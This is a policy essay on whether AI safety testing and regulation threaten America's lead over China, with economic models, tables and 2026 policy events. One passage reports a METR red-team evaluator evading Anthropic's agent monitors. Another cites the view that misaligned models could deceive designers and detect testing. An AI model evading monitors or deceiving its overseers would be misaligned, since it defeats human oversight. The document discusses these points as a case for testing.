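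For comparison, he cited a projection that allowing the direct chip sales to China then under discussion could cut America's lead in newly added computing power from about 30 times China's to 1.7 times. Anyone who opposes safety tests to protect that lead should therefore worry far more about chip exports, yet he noted that some of the loudest opponents of the tests supported the exports.

He also doubted that safety rules would slow America down on balance. Rules on data centre security make it harder for Chinese spies to steal models, and tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. Light rules now might also prevent a disaster that would lead a frightened government to impose much heavier ones.

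Alexander did not extend this defence to every AI law. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, for example, requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess every year whether it discriminates. That burden falls on thousands of small users, some of whom may give up on AI, and America's advantage in chips doesn't make up for it. He also conceded that ten rules costing 10% each could decide a close race.

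### Krishnan's reply

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of these points but rejected the conclusion. He objected that the calculation works only if a company can keep compliance separate from everything else it does, which no organisation can. Each extra person whose agreement a team needs slows the team down, an effect Krishnan calls "coordination friction". Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thinks it holds the business back by far more than 2.5%. He grants that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to justify the delay.

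Rules also tend to expand. Krishnan's examples are financial regulation after 2008, aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the US Food and Drug Administration, where he thinks sensible precautions created an apparatus that then grew. The number of rules increases too, as states legislate on different issues: Colorado on discrimination, Washington on deepfakes, California on disclosing training data, and Utah on chatbots that don't identify themselves as AI. Each law may be reasonable, but a company has to comply with each one differently, often without knowing what a vague term means.

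He suspected that more compliance would also put off the brilliant 22-year-olds the labs want to hire. One reader replied that the strong researchers he knew wanted to build AGI with some care and many of them had moved to Anthropic.

Krishnan was also less confident than Alexander about China. Its leaders may not believe in superintelligence now, but they could change their minds and redirect money quickly. He listed five unknowns, including how fast AI will improve, how hard alignment is and how much rules slow companies. Four settings for each give 1,024 possible futures, and he thinks Alexander's conclusion holds in only some of them. If AI becomes godlike, he thinks "losing is forever", but if it turns out to be an ordinary technology, losing the race would leave America in roughly Europe's position, which he considers tolerable.

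Krishnan is right that a budget can't measure friction. Alexander's own figure depends on this, because nine tenths of his first 1% comes from a few employees' informal guess. But Krishnan doesn't measure friction either, because the size of Facebook's legal department is no evidence of how much more Facebook would have produced without that department.

If compliance made every project at a company take 5% longer, the company would lose about 17 days of progress a year, several times Alexander's figure. At that rate, an eight-month lead over a rival with no such burden would last almost 14 years. To use up the lead in two years, compliance would have to make every project take about 50% longer. Disclosure rules are very unlikely to slow projects that much, but many layers of approval might.

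American AI rules have not grown steadily. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement, California replaced SB 1047 with a weaker law, and the White House shortened its proposed review of new models before signing the order. Krishnan's warning may still prove correct after a serious accident, which is also when Alexander expects heavy rules. Their practical advice is fairly similar. Krishnan favours protecting whistleblowers and testing models before release, and wants people to debate specific rules rather than regulation in general.

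### Money and computing power in 2026

Alexander's guess about METR's budget was slightly low. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in a database of nonprofits, lists METR's 2025 spending as $8.2 million. METR has since grown quickly, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. In January, Apollo Research changed from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, citing quickly growing market demand for its research and testing (Apollo Research, 2026).

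None of this changes the result much. Spending METR's entire $71 million on testing a single model that cost $25 billion to train would add 0.3% to the cost. The other main input, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, has also hardly changed from Forethought's October estimate of about nine to one.

The percentage depends much more on the cost of training. A $25 million testing programme is 0.1% of a $25 billion training run but 2.5% of a $1 billion one, and a start-up training a $50 million model could not afford it. A testing rule that applied to every developer would therefore favour the largest companies, which is a good reason to exempt small ones.

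Evaluators' budgets leave out much of the computing power used in tests because AI companies supply it. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which companies meter the use of their models). Tests of long tasks can use many tokens. By Alexander's conversion, a rule that diverted 10% of a company's training compute would delay the company by 17 to 33 days. That much compute would be extraordinary for testing, though a company might well use it for research into making models safer.

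Evaluators also take up the time of the AI company's staff. For METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and succeeded with modest effort. Anthropic had to provide access to internal systems, a burden that evaluators' accounts don't include, but it also learned that its monitors had weaknesses.

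### Fourteen, thirty or ninety days

In 2026, companies fought over how long government review could delay a new model. The May draft of the White House order gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed version allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Industry sources told CNN that many companies preferred a shorter review because AI was developing so rapidly, in a report carried by Style Magazine as *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*. Trump said the earlier draft "could've been a blocker".

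A safety review uses up more of a company's lead if the delays accumulate. Suppose a company takes four months to develop each model, and each one then waits 30 days for review. If its researchers start on the next model during the review, every model comes out 30 days late. If they have to wait for the review to end, the first model is 30 days late, the second 60 and the third 90.

The table compares the three review periods, assuming the company uses each period in full, its rival faces no delay and a month has 30 days.

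| Review | Share of an eight-month lead, one delay | Share of a four-month lead, one delay | Total delay by the third model, if delays accumulate | Model at which an eight-month lead is gone, if delays accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6% | 12% | 42 days | 18th |
| 30 days | 13% | 25% | 90 days | 8th |
| 90 days | 38% | 75% | 270 days | 3rd |

A 90-day review that delayed all later work would use up more than a third of a company's eight-month lead, while a 14-day review that ran alongside other work would barely reduce it.

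The June order is closer to the harmless case. It delays a model's release to outsiders but does not stop the developer from using the model internally, for instance to help build the next one. Like the May draft, it is voluntary and covers only models above a classified threshold of hacking ability, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A rule that forbade internal use before testing would also delay the next model, because AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors.

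Even a delay in release can set later models back a little, because companies learn from how customers use a model and spend the income on the next one. Customers may also wait longer than 30 days. Under the order, after the government's 30 days, the developer gives the model first to "trusted partners", such as banks and power companies that need to repair their software, and then to the public. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warns that the effects will therefore reach businesses that only use AI, and that nobody has yet defined "trusted partner". But Anthropic and OpenAI were already giving selected organisations early access, so part of this wait would have happened anyway.

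The 30-day review affects a company's lead over its competitors more than America's lead over China. American officials can use the model during the review, so delaying its public release by a month does little to help China gain a military advantage. The company loses a month of sales, and because the review is voluntary, it may lose them to an American competitor that declined to take part. A compulsory review would remove that disadvantage.

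Only the difference between the two countries' delays matters for the race with China, and Chinese developers also face reviews. Abiri reports that Baidu waited roughly six months in 2023 for the mandatory security assessment of its chatbot, ERNIE Bot. Once the paperwork was standardised, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks. The length of the first review under a new rule may therefore be a poor guide to how long later ones will take.

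Evaluators have proposed ways to test AI models that need not delay their release. METR thinks that regularly examining a whole company is much more promising for detecting misaligned AI than examining each model when it goes on sale. Apollo Research, like Amodei, wants evaluators embedded in the companies, partly because some dangerous behaviour appears long before a model is finished. But testing during development requires a company to trust outsiders with its most valuable secrets for much longer.

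### The cost of not knowing the rule

A company can plan around a 30-day review, but not around unexpected restrictions like those the White House put on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026. These began with export controls on two Anthropic models, ten days after Trump signed the June order and before anyone had implemented it. OpenAI then had to limit its newest model to roughly 20 government-approved partners.

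Executives at frontier companies told Politico that this was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). One called it "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Many in the industry had backed Trump because they expected him to leave AI alone. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, now saw "a real need for a formal process". Companies were afraid to press the White House for answers in case it punished them with more controls.

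Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the earlier neglect of safety for what he called "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". In PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), he argues that officials who had dismissed the risks had hired no experts and done no preparation, so they had to improvise when the risks became obvious. Khan has an interest in making Biden's policy look good by comparison, and the worst of the moratorium lasted only weeks. Still, an industry that had fought a 90-day voluntary review was soon asking for formal rules.

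The episode partly supports Alexander's claim that light rules can be cheaper than none. Trump had already signed a light rule, but it didn't prevent the crackdown. The framework existed only on paper, so officials had nothing to use when Amazon's chief executive went to the Treasury secretary with security concerns about Anthropic's models.

The uncertainty continued after the controls were eased. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials also circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory body for frontier developers, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. A developer deciding how many testers to hire for 2027 could not know which of these arrangements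 would apply.

### Evidence from other kinds of regulation

Economists have measured the effects of rules in other industries, and both sides of the AI debate cite the results. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations that recover some or all of the cost of complying, an idea that became known as the Porter hypothesis. Pollution is often wasted material, so a company that has to reduce it may find a cheaper way to work.

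Their evidence came mainly from case studies, which can establish that something happens but are a poor guide to how often. Advocates of AI rules often add similar cases. Abiri credits California's mandate for zero-emission vehicles with helping to create Tesla. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* gives a clearer example from 1974, when Congress limited how much cardholders could lose to fraud. Payment networks could no longer pass on the losses, so they developed one of the first commercial uses of neural networks, to spot unusual spending. A critic could list just as many rules that only cost money.

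Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato's 2017 review of the statistical studies found that environmental rules measurably harm trade, jobs and productivity in the short run, especially in energy-intensive industries, but that these effects are small compared with other trends. Rules also led to more innovation in clean technology, though apparently not enough to offset the regulated companies' costs. These findings are evidence against both the strong form of the Porter hypothesis, which holds that rules pay for themselves, and the idea that rules ruin a country's competitiveness.

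The best evidence that regulation can do economic harm comes from Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run, not counting the value of better privacy.

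Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the European Union and the United States before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. In their first estimates, from 2018, European firms made 17.6% fewer deals a week than they otherwise would have, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller. These estimates cover only the first months, when investors were least sure how regulators would apply the law. Some of the money may also have moved to the United States, which would widen the gap without reducing total investment.

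Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, calls the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. As Abiri summarises her 2024 article, she accepts that the GDPR imposes real costs, particularly on small firms, but attributes most of Europe's technological lag to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. This is compatible with the app and investment studies, because a law can do measurable damage and still explain only a small part of why Europe has no equivalent of Google.

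A more encouraging case is the "sandbox" that Britain's financial regulator has run since the mid-2010s, in which firms test new financial products under supervision. Abiri cites figures showing that sandbox firms got authorisation 40% faster than usual, and that those that completed their tests received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The investment figure is a poor measure of the sandbox's effect, because the regulator chooses promising firms and the weak ones drop out. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, whose study Abiri also cites, found a more believable increase of 15% in the money that firms raised after entering. The sandbox sped up an existing approval process, which is different from adding one where none existed.

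The GDPR results are less relevant to frontier AI. That law applied to millions of developers at once, and many were individuals whose apps earned almost nothing, so a modest legal bill was a reason to quit. Laws such as SB 53 apply to a handful of companies that spend billions. Colorado's act is much more like the GDPR, so the European evidence supports Alexander's distinction between rules for a few model developers and rules for everyone who uses AI.

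### Rules that are meant to slow development

The rules discussed so far cause delay only as a side effect, and a government would prefer a faster test that gave the same results. A speed limit or a pause is meant to cause delay, so its supporters can't answer the race argument by pointing to a 1% cost. If America alone paused for a year, it would lose an eight-month lead and end up four months behind. A limit that halved the pace of American progress would use up the same lead in 16 months if China kept its current speed.

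Supporters of such measures need a different defence. They can argue that the extra time prevents something worse than losing the lead, or that China will slow down too.

Testing rules can limit how quickly companies release models if the government has the power to refuse approval. Suppose a review takes 30 days and one model in ten fails and needs four more months of work. The average delay is then 42 days, but the company with the failed model waits 150. The extra four months are justified if the test was right, for example if the model would have helped criminals attack hospitals. If officials set the threshold badly or dislike the company, the delay has no benefit. The June order avoids this problem by ruling out mandatory licensing, but that also allows a developer to release a model that alarms the testers.

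Alexander's estimate of 1% to 2% does not cover a pause. He notes that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, including the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. But he thinks even a treaty that both countries obeyed would favor China, because America is currently concentrating on building AI and China on learning to make advanced chips. If both stopped training models, China could keep improving its chips and would be in a stronger position when the pause ended. He thinks a fair treaty would have to restrict Chinese chip development too, compensate America in some other way, or wait five to ten years for China to catch up in chips.

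## How long a lead lasts, and what China is aiming for

In 2026, informed people estimated that China was two months to a year behind the United States. They were measuring different things, and the gap also changed during the year.

### The American lead in late 2026

The longest consistent record of the gap between American and Chinese models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index of capability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of its index was American. The best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's testing centre similarly estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026).

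America's AI lead seemed to vanish in July, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes how this upset estimates of a gap of six to 12 months. A week later, British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3 trailed the strongest American models in cyberattack tests. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in software from the Chrome browser. It never took full control of the target,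 which the strongest models did about half the time.

That weakness may not have lasted. In *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, 박 (2026) reported that by late October DeepSeek ranked second in a cybersecurity evaluation, and Moonshot's next model was only three points behind the best American model on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. American companies then released stronger models. A month later, the concern was that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

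Critics of the race argument often cite the gap as a percentage rather than a length of time. Abiri's two percent describes early 2025 and is now out of date. Newer percentages conflict. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after a DeepSeek release in September. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March. Both may be accurate for the tests they use, but neither converts easily into time, because a three-point gain might take a month on an easy test and a year on a hard one.

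For general models that the public can use, four to nine months is a fair estimate of the American lead. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. The lowest estimate comes from Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who told China Daily that the gap had been two to three months since DeepSeek's breakthrough. None of these estimates covers models that companies keep for their own use, so the real American lead could be longer.

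A country can lead in more than AI models. Bauschard argues that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, and points out that one country might have the best mathematics model while the other uses AI in more factories and hospitals. The relative positions of the US and China vary a lot depending on the measure.

| Measure | Who was ahead in 2026 | By how much | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
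| General ability of released models | United States | About eight months in April | CAISI |
| Attacks on a simulated network | United States | 28.5 steps against 17 in July | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Production of AI chips | United States | Huawei's output is about 4% of Nvidia's, by computing capacity | The Decoder |
| Use on OpenRouter | China | DeepSeek's model ranked first | China Daily |
| Power supply | China | Its advantage is growing | JPMorganChase |

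The chip figure comes from an analysis that Anthropic cited in a policy paper. The Decoder adds that Huawei's share should fall to 2% in 2027. The figure overstates the American advantage in usable computing power because Chinese companies also smuggle in Nvidia chips and rent others in foreign data centres.

The adoption figure also covers only part of the market. Developers use OpenRouter to access many companies' models, but most people who use ChatGPT or Claude never use it. Still, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens there in 30 days, and price is a large part of the reason. Chinese models can cost as little as a seventeenth as much as comparable American ones, according to a CNAS report translated in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much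 of this use is hard to track.

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* calls hardware the clearest American advantage and describes energy as China's "expanding edge". China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, roughly eight times as much as the United States did, although much of it was solar and wind, which run only part of the time.

### How AI knowledge spreads

A lead of months lasts only as long as the leader makes discoveries faster than the rival can learn them. Arbel and Tokson think the rival usually learns quickly, and that a leader who speeds up often causes competitors to speed up too. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. When companies release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, rivals can build on the model directly. DeepSeek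 based some versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and Meta then reportedly assembled engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

Competitors can also learn from a closed model through distillation, which means putting many questions to a stronger model and training their own on the answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic wants tighter export controls and would benefit from them, so its account needs independent support. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) provides some. It draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and government documents, and finds increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output.

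Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them. Spies can also steal the models, which are stored in networked data centres owned by private companies and are easier targets than nuclear secrets in a government vault.

Sometimes a rival needs only to know that a method works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company disclosed little about how, but the release showed that the approach was worth the money. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson add that o1 made the contest depend less on chips, where China was weak, and more on algorithms, which Chinese researchers could invent as well as copy.

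Some technological leads do last for decades. Arbel and Tokson's own counterexamples are stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. Competitors can read about both, but matching them takes specialised factories, enormous investment and skills that engineers learn only by doing the work. The American lead in AI models therefore leaks to competitors, while the lead in chips mostly doesn't. A rule that requires tests before a model's release can shorten the lead in models but doesn't affect the lead in chips.

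Governments and companies can also slow the leaks. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of American computing power in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Z.ai, one of China's leading developers, had missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

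These reports only slightly weaken Arbel and Tokson's claim that AI knowledge is hard to contain, because they so far cover just a few weeks and the sources may have had reasons to exaggerate. Z.ai also released a smaller model that same week and said a new design let it match models several times its size. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, argues that American restrictions since 1989 have failed to slow Chinese technology, and reports some analysts' view that the restrictions sped it up by forcing China to rely on itself. He concedes that nobody can know how China would have done without them.

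### No finish line

Arbel and Tokson's main objection is that winning an AI race would not by itself give a country a lasting advantage. They see no moment in AI comparable to the Moon landing, which ended the space race. A better military system gives one side an advantage until the other copies it, and then the competition continues. They think a country could win permanently only by using a temporary advantage to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. If officials have that in mind, Arbel and Tokson want them to say so openly.

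They also expect the economic prize to be modest. A customer can replace one AI model with another in an afternoon, whereas a social network is hard to leave because it becomes more useful as more people join. They admit there are strong arguments on both sides about whether any AI company will find a way to keep its customers.

A lead in AI can matter even if the race has no finish line. A country that stays eight months ahead in cyberattack could keep doing its rival real damage. But if losing ground in AI is like losing ground in aircraft engines or medicines, legislators should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a testing rule as they would for rules in those industries. The race argument justifies much larger sacrifices only if a temporary lead can become permanent.

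### If AI speeds up AI research

The best reply to Arbel and Tokson is that a lead of a few months might grow before the rival catches up. Once AI systems can do most AI research, the leader's models help to build better models, which help to build still better ones. Arbel and Tokson answer that technologies usually run into diminishing returns, and that shortages of hardware, factories and electricity would hold the leader back. Unless growth is exponential, they write, competitors will catch up soon after their own systems start to improve themselves.

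A simple calculation suggests that a lead can last equally long whether or not growth is exponential, so arguments about the lead should focus on something else. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead when they reach a level at which AI makes their research five times faster. By the time Chinese developers reach that level, the Americans have made progress that would have taken 40 months at the old rate. If Chinese research then also becomes five times faster, Chinese developers make the same progress in eight months. The lead is therefore still eight months, as it would be under exponential growth, provided that the follower takes the same path later.

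Such a speed-up could matter in two ways. First, the same eight-month lead would mean a much bigger difference in ability, perhaps big enough for the leader to disable the rival's defences before they improve. Second, the follower's speed-up might be smaller, because research takes computing power and the United States has about nine times as much of it as China. If Chinese research became only twice as fast, China would need 20 months to cover the 40 months' worth of research, and the lead would keep growing after that.

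The evidence from 2026 supports the premise only in part. Amodei's September essay relies partly on it, and Rendall and colleagues think the large role of AI coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of the process. But if that process were already multiplying the American lead, Chinese models should have fallen further behind during the year. On most tests of released models, they got closer until the autumn, and blocked distillation and scarce chips are enough to explain why they then began to slip. Chinese developers have coding agents too. This comparison is far from conclusive, though, because the leading companies may have made gains that show up only in models they haven't released.

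If AI compresses 40 months of progress into eight, as this reply assumes, people also have only eight months instead of 40 to find and fix problems. Rendall and colleagues note that a misaligned system would have reasons to deceive its designers, and that current models can often detect when someone is testing them. A speed-up that makes winning more valuable therefore also makes the winner more likely to lose control of its system. Because the speed-up strengthens the case for testing as well as the case for staying ahead, it can't be a reason to give up tests to stay ahead.

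A lead that grew this fast could also provoke the rival. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear power over a technology that many officials regard as science fiction, but think the danger would rise if one side saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself. Bauschard similarly argues that, in the case of Taiwan, which supplies much of the world's advanced chips, a lead that Americans regard as safe could look to Beijing like a shrinking opportunity to act.

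### What China is aiming for

China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use, although the race narrative treats China as a competitor for the same prize. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 aimed to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It set adoption targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan also called for spreading AI through the economy, and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

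Kulacki heard a similar account in Tokyo in December 2025 from an unnamed AI expert at a leading Chinese university. The expert said that large Chinese companies were pursuing AGI, but that the idea wasn't driving Party policy or most investment. The expert also said that hundreds of smaller firms were competing to sell useful products, with much more attention to robots and manufacturing than in the United States. This is one person's view, reported by an organisation that campaigns for cooperation, but it fits the published plans. Rendall and colleagues reach the same conclusion about superintelligence.

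The finances of the smaller developers, at least, also fit this picture. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026), or about 0.4% of the cost of a $25 billion training run. But its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. A company with that valuation can raise a lot of capital, so low revenue is weak evidence that it will stay out of the most expensive kind of competition.

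Those who think China is racing point to how it behaves at the frontier. The House committee concluded that Beijing deliberately uses open-weight models, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. China also has dozens of serious AI developers by Gul's (2026) count in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compared with three American frontier developers, so a setback at one need not slow the country down. In a May 2026 paper on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic warned that the Communist Party could catch up if democracies squandered their lead in computing power. ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI, accuses the company in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* of treating such beliefs as articles of faith and ignoring contrary evidence.

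Much of this disagreement comes from using "race" for different contests. The committee's findings are good evidence that China wants the world to use its models, which is also what Sriram Krishnan of the White House means by winning. They aren't evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. A country that wants market share has reasons to care about reliability and its customers' trust, and it gains little from a model its own government can't control. But China's aims could change. Its companies already have researchers who want to build AGI, and if Beijing decided that AGI was close and decisive, it could redirect money and chips to them within months.

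### China's own AI rules

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does at the federal level, which counts against the claim that regulation makes a country lose the race. Chatbots must pass security assessments before release, and since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, supports AI research and calls for ethical standards and risk monitoring. Chinese developers closed much of the gap while subject to most of these rules.

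However, many of the rules exist to protect the Party's control over information, and a model can pass a political review and still be dangerous. When the British and American testers asked Kimi K3 to develop cyberattacks, its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. China's example shows that a country can delay its developers and still catch up, but it is much weaker evidence that China is guarding against the catastrophic risks that American safety bills address.

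In the second half of 2026, there were some signs that Beijing was giving safety more weight. The most concrete was the incident hotline it agreed with Washington in September. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in July, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, presented his country as promoting shared rules and wider access to AI. The article also quotes Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, who said that containing China was taking up so much American attention that safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside".

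Xin's diagnosis matches that of the race argument's American critics. But a state newspaper has an interest in printing it, and Xin attached the condition that AI governance must not lock in existing advantages or hold back other countries' development. Beijing appears willing to discuss safety as long as the discussion doesn't keep China in second place. Chinese companies delaying models because of dangerous abilities would be better evidence, but outsiders have little chance to see that.

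Some Chinese experts are also more open about the country's weaknesses than the race narrative would suggest. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, said in China Daily that China still lagged in original innovation and had built computing capacity it couldn't fully use, because domestic chips run on incompatible software. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, wanted China to produce more breakthroughs of its own instead of improving existing methods.

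### If American rules slow China too

If Chinese developers depend on American discoveries, a rule that slows American companies will also slow Chinese ones. The usual calculation, in which every month of American delay shortens the lead by a month, assumes that China would continue at full speed. Let *d* be the share of Chinese progress that stops when American progress stops. A delay shortens the lead by the length of the delay multiplied by 1 − *d*. If *d* is one half, a 30-day delay shortens the lead by 15 days.

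This could greatly affect Amodei's plan, which allows democracies to slow down only by the length of their lead. With an eight-month lead, a one-year slowdown stays within that limit if *d* is at least one third, and a two-year slowdown does if *d* is at least two thirds.

Nobody has measured *d*, and it would probably change during a slowdown. It would be low at first, because Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already on sale and papers already public. It would rise as they used up that material and had to make their own discoveries. A pause might therefore let China catch up fairly quickly but not pull far ahead. That would be tolerable for someone who mainly fears a dominant China, but not for someone who thinks America needs a large lead.

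The effect on America's lead also depends on the type of safety rule. Testing a model before public release delays Chinese companies as well as the American developer, because until the release they can't train on the model's answers or see proof that a new method works. The developer can continue its internal work in the meantime. A limit on training slows that work, while Chinese companies remain free to study everything already released. Pre-release testing is therefore one of the safety measures least likely to make America lose its lead.

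## When safety and infrastructure investment are complements

Delaying a model's public release by a month for a test hardly affects America's lead over China, but it may cost the owner of a data centre a month's income. The owner also benefits if the test makes the service less likely to fail later. The earlier example of the $10 billion data centre left out delay, but a simple model can include it.

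### A model with delay

Suppose a company builds *K* data centres and puts an amount of effort *S* into safety. The value of the data centres is

*V* = *p*(*S*) × exp(−*aD*(*S*)) × *RK* − *cK*

Here *p* is the chance that the data centres stay in use, *D* is the delay in months that the safety work causes (not a lead, as in the race models), and *a* is the share of value that a month's delay destroys. *R* is the income from one data centre if the service starts on time and nothing stops it, and *c* is the data centre's cost. The exponential function, exp, makes each month of delay remove the same percentage of the remaining value.

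Building one more data centre adds *p* × exp(−*aD*) × *R* − *c*, which is the marginal return on infrastructure. Differentiating it with respect to *S* gives the effect of a little more safety effort on that return:

*R* × exp(−*aD*) × (*p*′ − *apD*′)

In this expression *p*′ is the increase in the chance of staying in use from one more unit of safety effort, and *D*′ is the extra delay from the same unit. Everything outside the brackets is positive, so the effect is positive when *p*′ is greater than *apD*′, or equivalently when

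*p*′/*p* > *aD*′

Safety and infrastructure are complements when *p*′/*p* is larger than *aD*′ and substitutes when it is smaller. More safety therefore makes the next data centre more valuable if it raises the chance of staying in use by a larger percentage than the delay reduces income.

Neither *R* nor *c* appears in the condition, so a boom in demand for AI can't change whether a safety measure is good or bad, though it makes a good one worth more money and a bad one more expensive.

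The model is only an illustration. It treats every shutdown as permanent and leaves out competitors and any harm that doesn't reduce the owner's income. The chance *p* is also a guess, because the industry is too young to have a record of how often safety work has kept a data centre from standing empty.

### How much delay is worth accepting

Suppose safety effort raises the chance of staying in use from 0.90 to 0.95, and each month of delay reduces the value of the data centre by 2%. That loss is about right for chips that would earn a steady income for 50 months but stand idle for one of them. The effort breaks even at a delay of D* months, where exp(0.02*D*) = 0.95/0.90, so D* is about 2.7 months. If the delay is shorter, the effort more than pays for itself, before counting the wages and computing power it uses.

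With these figures, a 30-day review would raise the expected income from 90% of its maximum to about 93%, while a 90-day review would lower it to 89.5%. If the figures were right, the White House's change from 90 days to 30 in its order on new models would have turned the review from a substitute for infrastructure investment into a complement to it.

These assumptions could easily be wrong, and the result is sensitive to them. The table gives the longest delay that is worthwhile under different assumptions.

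| Chance of staying in use | 2% of value lost a month | 5% lost a month | 10% lost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.70 to 0.90 | 12.6 months | 5.0 months | 2.5 months |
| From 0.90 to 0.95 | 2.7 months | 1.1 months | 0.5 months |
| From 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.5 months | 0.2 months | 0.1 months |

An executive who thinks the service has a 2% chance of being shut down will see a one-month test as a waste of money, while an executive who thinks the chance is 30% will see it as a bargain if it removes most of the danger. Both can be rational. Much of the disagreement over whether safety is a brake or an investment may come from different estimates of how likely a shutdown is.

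The cost of delay also depends on what the data centre does in the meantime. If it keeps serving the company's previous model and earns four fifths as much as it would with the new one, a month's delay costs 0.4% of its value instead of 2%. The break-even delay then rises to more than 13 months. A test that left a newly built data centre with nothing to run would be much more expensive.

Each extra month of testing usually brings a smaller gain. Suppose one month of tests raises the chance of staying in use from 0.90 to 0.95, and a second month raises it only to 0.96. If each month of testing loses 2% of income, the expected income is 90% of the maximum with no tests, 93.1% after one month and 92.2% after two. Two months of testing are better than none, but the company should stop after one. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether safety in general is a complement to infrastructure,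 because the answer can change from one month of testing to the next.

### How safety protects the income

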